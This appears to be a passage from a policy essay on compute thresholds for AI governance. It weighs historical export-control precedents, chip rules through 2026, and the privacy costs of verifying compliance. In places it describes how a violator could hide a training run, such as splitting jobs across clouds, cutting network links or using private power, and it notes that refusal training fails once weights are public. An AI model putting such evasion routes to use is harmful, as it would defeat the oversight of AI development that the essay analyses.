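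The experiments in the original 2017 transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs of the time. One H100 at 40 percent use could do the same number in about 28 hours. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, this work would be 250 times too small to need approval. Anyone could do it on an unmonitored cluster, and only the ban on research would prohibit it.

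The experiments for nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these innovations were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some of the experiments still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Those for ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, used machines with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. A limit on hardware would have stopped that work even though a limit on total operations would not, so imposing both would probably block more innovations than either would alone.

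The estimates could be too low or too high. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in each paper, so the figures leave out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies have kept secret. But the researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a strict cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. Barnett also thinks a cap might push researchers toward innovations that suit small amounts of compute, which would undermine a regime meant to keep small clusters harmless.

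Some evidence suggests that caps would work better in future. Among innovations whose experiments took more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about doubled each year. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will involve about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could then slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. But richer labs may have used more compute because they had it, and researchers may have needed much less than they used.

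Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which is a stronger reason to think scale matters. An innovation like this may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers with little compute could miss it or fail to persuade anyone to use it.

This is compatible with Barnett's results, because inventing a method can take little compute even if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. A compute cap would then slow the improvement of the most advanced models more than the invention of new methods. That helps less when the goal is to keep a fixed capability from spreading. Once the capability exists, followers need to find ways to reproduce it with less compute, and a cap leaves them free to experiment at that smaller scale.

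### Whether there is a natural minimum

The compute needed for a capability can't fall forever, since training a useful model must take some computation. If the minimum were high enough, inspectors could set the threshold there and never have to lower it. No theory predicts the minimum for a dangerous capability, so people often look to the human brain for a clue.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. At that rate, a human's learning from birth to adulthood, taken as 30 years or about 10⁹ seconds, would amount to about 10²⁴ operations. Ajeya Cotra used this figure in 2020 as one of several biological reference points to forecast when people would build transformative AI.

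This happens to be the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but it isn't a firm minimum, because the estimate of the brain's speed is very uncertain. Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, which would put the lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶.

Even an exact figure for the brain would not establish how little compute is needed to train a dangerous model. A child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so a developer who starts from random numbers may need extra compute. But the developer may also need much less than a human lifetime of learning, because evolution need not have produced the most efficient way to learn, and a model doesn't need all of a person's abilities to be dangerous. AlphaFold 2, a specialized model, took less than a tenth of 10²⁴ operations to train. A developer who starts with a published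 model can also skip most of the training.

The human example is better evidence for than against the possibility of training AI with much less computing power. Scher and colleagues use it this way, noting that present AI models need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

A minimum at 10²⁴ operations would also not solve the detection problem. At 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 100 H100s could perform that many operations in about ten months, and a facility of that size is far below the detection floor of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility at that floor could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same time, so the minimum would have to be about a hundred times the human-lifetime figure before inspectors could rely on finding the facility. A minimum of 10²⁴ would still keep training off gaming cards, because even a single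 H100 working at the same rate would need about 80 years to reach it.

### When AI does the research

Interviews, auditors and employment records can reveal what human researchers are doing. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that such controls would be far less effective if AI systems could do AI research themselves. A small group could then do the work of a large one without recruiting anyone whose departure from a university or company would be noticed.

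Automated research would also weaken the distinction between training and inference on which the agreement depends. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because they judged in August 2025 that those models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI much by themselves. The cryptography findings suggest that this judgment should be reconsidered, since unreleased models have now helped find mathematical weaknesses in systems that experts had studied for years. Finding flaws in cryptography differs from designing better training methods, but both involve original technical research.

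If a permitted model can do such research, it is no longer enough for inspectors to confirm that a data center is only running models. They would also have to know what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and they aren't sure how reliable it could become. Barnett counts a model that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it can't do any direct harm, because it could help produce one that does. To avoid this problem, governments would have to set the training limit low enough to prevent anyone from building such models.

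Developers could train their models to refuse forbidden research, much as Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to stop theirs from helping with attacks on cryptography. This may work while the developer controls the model and can watch how customers use it, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, as the tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards showed.

Automation might make limits on compute more effective, though. If AI could supply ideas and write code very cheaply, progress would be limited mainly by the computing power needed to run experiments and the AI researchers. A cap that mattered little to the human researchers in Barnett's study could then matter a great deal. But a quarter of the innovations in that study needed almost no computation to test, and automated researchers could keep finding such improvements under a strict cap.

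### Why slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile

As a side effect, a successful research ban would give developers a reason to train models for longer. At present, a very long run is usually a mistake, because a rival that starts later can use better technology and more money.

Epoch AI turned this observation into a formula for the longest run that makes sense. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and can't upgrade the chips or methods once training begins. A run of L years has to start L years before that date. If chips, methods and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing done by the deadline is proportional to:

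L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with a longer run and the second falls, because an earlier start means worse technology. The product is greatest when L equals 1/g. Written out in full, the bound is:

L = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. The same bound applies to someone who wants to reach a fixed capability as early as possible. Waiting to start the run gets them there sooner only while the run would take longer than 1/g.

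Epoch AI's original calculation for growing budgets left out better algorithms and gave about nine months. Rahman included all three kinds of growth, and compared current conditions with those expected under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues:

| | Current growth per year | Growth per year under strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.37 times | 1.06 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 1.5 times |
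| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 1.03 times |
| Sum of the logarithms | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest worthwhile run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the current bound on the length of a training run is only about three months. Developers have nevertheless been lengthening their runs, and Epoch AI estimates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

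Extending a run from 4.5 months to 740 days would let the same chips perform about 5.4 times as many operations. Unlike a limit on cluster size, a limit on total operations already accounts for this, because it applies however long the run takes. Measured by the number of chips inspectors need to find, the longer run would cancel about four years of progress at the slower rate of 50 percent a year.

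This weakens the case for the 16-chip limit, which rests partly on the view that a two-year run is impractical. Under Rahman's assumptions about the agreement's effect, such a run would be just short enough to make sense. But with the slower 16-bit format and 40 percent use, the cluster would get less than halfway to 10²⁴ in that time, so the limit would still have some margin.

Rahman notes that a longer run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover it, which would push violators toward shorter runs. Lowering the limit to eight chips would double the time needed, but inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters.

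## What controls on supercomputers, encryption, nuclear material and AI chips show

No government has yet kept a limit on AI training in force through years of falling training costs. But the United States has limited exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and ordinary computers kept catching up with those limits. Its attempts to control encryption and nuclear material had very different results from each other, and it has also restricted exports of AI chips since 2022.

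### Supercomputers

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this unworkable, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them and selling them through many dealers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tell this history in *Building on the Basics*, a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments. In January 1985 the government lifted controls on early models such as the IBM PC-XT but kept them on the most powerful machines, which could help other states design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. The leading supercomputer makers were American and Japanese, and from 1984 the two governments coordinated supercomputer exports.

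At first, officials worked from a list of about ten machines. In 1991 they switched to a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A formula estimates a computer's MTOPS from its design, so the rating is closer to the machine's top speed than to its speed on real work. The Intel 386, a common chip in personal computers of the late 1980s, had a rating of about 6 MTOPS.

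*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes most of the later changes. The first two figures in the table defined a supercomputer. The figures from 1996 onward are the limits for countries the United States considered a proliferation risk, including China, Russia and India. Some changes took effect months after the date shown.

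| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
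| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions to the threshold between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised it nearly a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so even a slow one ran at 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991. Without these increases, the government would have had to license the export of every office computer.

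The computer threshold rose, whereas a threshold for a dangerous AI capability has to fall, but both change because dangerous work becomes possible on common machines. A given weapons calculation takes a fixed amount of computing, so each time the government raised the threshold, it gave up denying other countries the calculations that the newly permitted machines could do. Engineers designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter at the time, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1994, that machine no longer counted as a supercomputer. The controls lasted because they moved with the most powerful computers. Keeping the F-22 calculations from other countries would have required controls on desktop computers.

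### A test for any threshold

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to decide whether a threshold was worth having at all. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three things are true. Some application that matters to national security must need a fast computer, some hostile or unstable country must have the skills to use one for it, and officials must be able to control computers that fast. A workable threshold, X, therefore has to lie in a range:

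L < X < U

L is the performance of the fastest computers that officials can't control. U is the lowest performance above L that an important application needs. To estimate L, Goodman and colleagues looked at how small the machines were, how many existed, how many companies and dealers sold them, and whether a buyer could easily expand a permitted machine into a faster one. They also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature.

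In mid-1995 they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found a group of weapons research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another group, starting at about 10,000, that included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would have covered both groups, but only for a year or two. They recommended a review at least every twelve months. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 in January 1996 and left it there for three and a half years. By then, their forecast for L was well above that limit.

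Goodman and colleagues also suspected that most military applications could already run on computers whose spread could not be controlled, or would be able to by 2000. They had only about three months for the study and called this a conjecture. If it was right, raising the threshold gave up little, because the government had already lost control of most of the applications it cared about.

For AI, the range between L and U narrows from both ends, because better chips raise L, as they did in the 1990s, and better algorithms lower U. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a hidden facility just small enough to escape detection could perform about 10²⁶ operations in four months. A capability that takes fewer operations to train therefore fails the test unless officials can keep the chips from reaching the facility.

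### Industry pressure, clusters and a new measure

Ordinary machines did eventually overtake the limits, but the government raised some of the limits early. The White House justified the January 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together approached 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the companies that May, it found that only Unisys was making one and that several of the others had no plans to. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department hadn't done a formal study to check it.

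GAO had raised similar doubts about the 1996 increase. In testimony summarized in *Export Controls*, it concluded that China, Russia and similar countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in those countries to foreign competitors. Part of the thousandfold rise therefore reflects commercial pressure rather than control already lost.

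Clusters were a more serious problem for the regime. A buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, into one powerful system. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO reported that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for a single machine at the time. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, although running one was harder than building it. In a 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster still couldn't match a single supercomputer. These limitations are less of an obstacle in AI, where developers already train models on clusters and have mature software for doing so.

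The government replaced MTOPS in 2006, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS had exaggerated the scientific value of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted the short calculations they used for video and sound. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a computer's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 if it has the specialized vector processors found in some supercomputers and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The bureau set the limit at 0.75, which allowed an ordinary machine 2.5 trillion operations per second but a vector machine only 0.83 trillion. It chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already among the 500 fastest systems in the world.

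The revisions continued under the new measure. By early 2023 the limit was 29 weighted teraflops, and *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 because servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed the old limit. The countries that agreed on the increase expected it to allow for "a few years' growth" before they needed another.

Enforcement was imperfect. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe reports that Russia evaded the license rules to get 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing center in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute, and the United States got it back in 1997. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer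 fast enough to need controlling. Each increase in the threshold made some of these inspections unnecessary, but a falling AI threshold would add new sites to inspect without removing any old ones.

### Encryption

Until the 1970s, strong encryption required special machines or a mainframe, and governments did most of the research. In the late 1970s, university researchers published public-key methods such as RSA, which let two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Anyone could then read about these methods, but few people owned a computer fast enough to use them comfortably until about the early 1990s, so scarce computing power limited their spread for more than a decade.

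The American government limited exports of encryption but never restricted its use at home. Most companies didn't want to make separate products for home and abroad, so the export limit also weakened what Americans could buy. For years the limit for most products was a 40-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). In December 1996 the Clinton administration raised it to 56 bits and allowed keys of any length if a third party held a spare that the police could obtain.

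A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1997, someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work, which would have taken the same equipment about 26 years. Before the decade ended, a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The keys that the government allowed companies to export were becoming too weak to protect anyone's data.

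Foreign suppliers also made the limit pointless. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of those products used strong encryption. In January 2000, the U.S. Department of Commerce let American companies export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals almost everywhere, usually after a single technical review. The remaining restrictions applied mainly to some foreign governments and to countries the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

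The controls on encryption therefore failed for reasons that also apply to AI: people could copy the software, the hardware became cheap, and other countries had the same knowledge. But encryption mainly protects people. When the controls ended, the police and intelligence agencies lost some of their ability to read messages, while banks, shops and ordinary users became safer. An AI capability that helps attackers more than defenders would do lasting harm if controls on it failed in the same way. A government that feared such harm might accept far greater sacrifices than the Clinton administration did before giving up, so encryption is a poor guide to how hard a government would fight to keep control of AI.

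In codebreaking, the offensive side of cryptography, even the developers favor secrecy, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they found in 2026.

### Nuclear material

Nuclear controls have lasted much longer than those on encryption. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attribute this to nuclear weapons' dependence on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. (A bomb can also use plutonium, but making that takes a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel.) Even so, enforcement has required the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

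Uranium enrichment became cheaper. The first large plants pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which took about fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges use for the same work. Centrifuges also fit in smaller buildings that are easier to hide. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

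Nuclear controls survived cheaper enrichment because physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs and how much work it takes to enrich it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Separating that much from natural uranium takes about the same amount of work whatever machine does it. Centrifuges reduced the cost of each unit of work, much as better chips reduce the cost of each operation. Enrichment has no equivalent of better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed and account for most of the fall in AI training costs.

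This protection would disappear if a bomb needed less uranium every year, as in Toner's imaginary example. AI is even harder to control than such a bomb, because a trained model can be copied any number of times, whereas each bomb needs its own uranium.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leaders within months. This is too strong for the most advanced models, which still take huge numbers of chips to train, and TSMC and ASML are chokepoints at least as narrow as any in the nuclear supply chain. The argument is much more convincing for a fixed capability, because the number of chips needed to reach it keeps shrinking. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. A regime that depends on one chokepoint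 could fail suddenly if a single discovery greatly cut the computing power needed for training.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American controls on AI chips are newer than any of these precedents, and the government has already changed them many times.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter | Rivalry with China |
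| October 2023 | New performance limits, and coverage of Chinese companies' foreign units | Tighter | Circumvention |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter | Circumvention and China's own chipmaking |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing for chips and some closed model weights | Tighter | Circumvention and rivalry |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Circumvention |
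| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the worldwide system | Looser | Politics |
| July 2025 | Promise of licenses for the H20 | Looser | Politics |
| September 2025 | Extension of trade restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter | Circumvention |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser | Politics |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of some chips for China | Looser | Politics |
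| May 2026 | Guidance confirming coverage of Chinese companies' foreign units | Tighter | Circumvention |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, and licenses for five more countries | Tighter | Circumvention and politics |

Companies usually found a way around one rule before the government wrote the next. The 2022 limit covered chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The main limit was 4,800, low enough to cover Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090.

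Chinese companies could also buy chips through their offices in other countries. From November 2023, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The bureau restated this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), evidently because it thought some exporters had missed or ignored it.

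A Chinese developer could still rent chips in Malaysia, for example, and train a model on them without buying or importing any. The rule of November 19, 2026 restricts this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. On the assumptions used earlier, they could perform 10²⁵ training operations in a little over five months.

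The limit is far below the detection floor, but officials don't have to find the building, because they can hold suppliers and operators responsible for what they know about their customers. The rule adds linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers only after its chips arrive. Data centers that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a license.

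The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### Politics and efficiency

Most of the loosening had political causes. The Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in its last week, and industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but formally repealed most of it only in a November 2026 rule. The repeal also removed the framework's control on closed model weights.

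The US government also eased its controls because of a trade truce with China. In September 2025, it had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own. A Federal Register (2025) notice suspended that extension from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.

In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licenses for certain chips going to China. This made sales of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, possible. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. Buyers must also check their own customers to keep banned organizations from using the chips remotely. Nvidia had faster chips by then, so the decision resembles those of the 1990s, when the government raised its limits on computer exports to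 stop controlling older machines while still controlling newer ones.

Politics can also produce tighter rules. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November 2026 rule, although the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it. The rule came days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping and soon after a scandal over chips reaching Chinese customers. The loophole had existed for years, so the scandal and the struggle inside the administration probably explain the timing better than any change in technology.

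More efficient training does not seem to have caused any of the changes in the table, so the chip controls are weak evidence on whether a government could keep lowering a threshold as algorithms improve. The controls have mainly aimed to keep Chinese developers behind American ones at the frontier. The changes do show how much work it takes to close gaps in controls, even when the supply chain is narrow and the aim is modest.

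### Smuggling and China's remaining gap

The best-documented recent case of suspected diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying AI computing to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, reports in November 2026 said that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. Despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary and others, the department delayed for months before blacklisting Megaspeed and six other organizations in Southeast Asia on November 23. The case suggests that enforcement can stall even after officials have found a suspect, but it can't show how many chips smugglers have moved in total.

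Rhodium Group also estimates how far China could catch up under two American policies. In the permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium compares all AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies.

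| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is about the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with roughly 40 percent less computing power in 2027. By 2030, China's own factories matter as much as American policy. The gap would be fivefold under the permissive policy if those factories expand slowly, or under the strict policy if they expand quickly. Rhodium Group considers something between the two policies most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

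Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, so a gap in compute can also be expressed as a delay. If the leader has G times as much compute as the follower and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the follower can train what the leader can train today after about ln(G) / ln(a) years. This assumes that both put the same share of their compute into one training run, that the follower's total compute stays constant, and that the follower has the latest methods. A sevenfold gap then delays the follower by about 1.8 years if efficiency triples each year, or about ten months if it grows tenfold. Widening the gap to twelvefold adds about six months at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

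These delays apply to a country trying to train the most advanced models, and they shrink as a capability gets older and needs a smaller share of anyone's chips. Toner similarly thinks that export controls can realistically reduce the number of organizations able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but that they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement.

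## What tighter controls cost in privacy

To stop people from amassing GPUs at home, a government has to know what hardware they keep there. Today's compute controls are far less intrusive because they mostly concern large companies. But if the controls have to cover a fixed capability, they must extend to smaller facilities whenever the compute needed for that capability falls. Inspectors then need more personal kinds of information to tell which facilities matter.

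### Who comes under scrutiny

The table shows what the regime would cover as it extends to smaller amounts of computing power. The counts of data centers and businesses come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the figure for personal computers is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| Smallest facility that matters | Who comes under scrutiny | How many | Main data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents | Owners of large data centers | 335 to 1,325 worldwide | Chip counts, power use, records of each job |
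| 0.1 megawatts, or 100 H100-equivalents | Owners of small data centers, and customers who rent clusters | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide | Customers' identities, hours rented, stated purposes |
| 0.1 megawatts, possibly hidden | Businesses that use a lot of electricity around the clock | Millions in the United States alone | Electricity records, network traffic, site visits |
| One gaming card | Owners of personal computers | Hundreds of millions | What people run on their own machines |

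Owners of large data centers would have to tell inspectors what their chips were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what a company's records could contain. They want AI companies to spend less of their computing power on making models more capable, and to prove it by disclosing how they divide it. Each company would log every job with its user, type of chip, time and GPU-hours. For research, the log would also include the code and datasets. For a customer's use of a model, it would include the customer's login or access key and a transcript, unless the customer had arranged for the company to keep none. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its methods, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had classed as not making models more capable. An outside auditor would verify the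 disclosure.

The disclosure wouldn't need to identify any customers, and most wouldn't notice anything. But the auditor would presumably need some access to the log, which at a large AI company could hold the conversations of millions of people. Even at this size, then, the number of buildings understates how many people the controls affect. AI companies already store much of this information for their own purposes, so the added intrusion depends on who else may look at it and how long the company must keep it.

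Cloud companies can also question the people who rent their chips. Ansari describes checks in which the company verifies a customer's identity, finds out who ultimately owns the business, and asks who its key staff are and what the chips are for. Under a milder proposal by Egan and Heim, the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached the legal threshold. The company wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code.

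The threshold determines who has to go through these checks. Sastry and colleagues calculate that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so no individual, university lab or start-up would reach that level. MIRI puts the cost of 10²⁴ operations at around a million dollars, which many start-ups can afford. At the same price per operation, 10²² operations would cost about $10,000, which a graduate student with a small grant could afford.

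Customers can also divide a job among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, a developer could have disguised that training run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would have to share records about their customers, including the small ones, to detect this.

Inspectors have to look for signs of a hidden facility from outside. Electricity companies could search their records for customers whose use stays high and level day and night. At 0.1 megawatts, this search would turn up supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges as well as data centers. It would miss anyone who generated their own power.

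Network traffic is even less useful. A training run's distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building, while the outside connection carries only occasional transfers of data, software and finished files. The operator can remove even that signal by disconnecting the cluster from the internet. An agency that monitored every business's traffic would learn a lot about ordinary companies and miss a careful violator. If other evidence pointed to a particular building, investigators could place sensors nearby to detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm suspicions rather than to search for violations.

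Interviews and employment records let officials monitor people instead of buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes interviews and whistleblower programs as likely to be effective. These methods affect relatively few people as long as dangerous training requires rare expertise. If any of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences could reproduce a dangerous capability, officials would have to track far more careers. They would also learn less from each interview, because a small facility employs fewer people who might know about a violation.

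From the outside, a personal computer running a dangerous model looks the same as one running a game. A gaming card uses less electricity than a hair dryer, and its owner doesn't have to connect it to the internet. To tell the difference, the authorities would need to monitor what the computer runs or search the home. Sastry and colleagues point out that computing is now part of almost everything people do, including their politics, social lives and health care, so a record of what someone computes can reveal very private information.

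### Why false alarms outnumber violators

As the threshold falls, more people have the means to commit a violation, but hardly any of them want to. Lowering it from 10 megawatts to 0.1 raises the number of data centers that meet it from at most 1,325 to at least 10,000. Searching ordinary businesses for hidden facilities raises the number of candidates to a million or more. The proportion of guilty sites would stay the same only if the number of violators grew as quickly. It probably wouldn't, because violators also need a motive and technical skill, which cheaper computing doesn't provide, but nobody knows how many violators there would be.

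Suppose that there are ten hidden sites among a million candidates. A test correctly flags 99 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will then flag 10 × 0.99, or about ten, hidden sites and 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000, innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is really a hidden one is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand, even though the test is 99 percent accurate. The same test works much better on a short list:

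| Candidates, including ten hidden sites | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

With a million candidates, an alarm would have even odds of being true only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent site in 100,000. Inspectors could instead apply a second test to the flagged sites. If it was equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records for this reason. But some innocent sites would probably be flagged by both methods. A cold-storage warehouse, for example, has a constant electrical load and large cooling equipment. Concealment makes the odds worse, because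 it reduces true alarms without affecting false ones.

Inspectors would also have to check the flagged sites. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and at that rate checking 10,000 sites would take 500 years. A government could inspect far more sites on its own territory, but thousands of innocent businesses would have to let officials in. If personal computers were flagged, each false alarm could lead to a search of somebody's home.

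### Verification that protects privacy

Engineers hope to avoid much of this intrusion with methods that show whether an operator followed a rule and reveal nothing else. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive only a yes or a no. They compare this with the "information barriers" developed for nuclear arms control, which let inspectors confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without learning its design.

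One such method is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a computation followed certain steps without revealing the data or the model. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents anyone from swapping them later. The operator then computes a proof that anyone can check within seconds.

Most of the computing time goes into producing the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a full training run that takes 100 H100s four months, the same chips would need more than 300 years to prove it.

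In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also think that proving a large model's whole training run would take too much computation to be practical, so they prove the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then answers the questions with the committed model and proves its score. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The auditor learns the score but not the weights or the training data.

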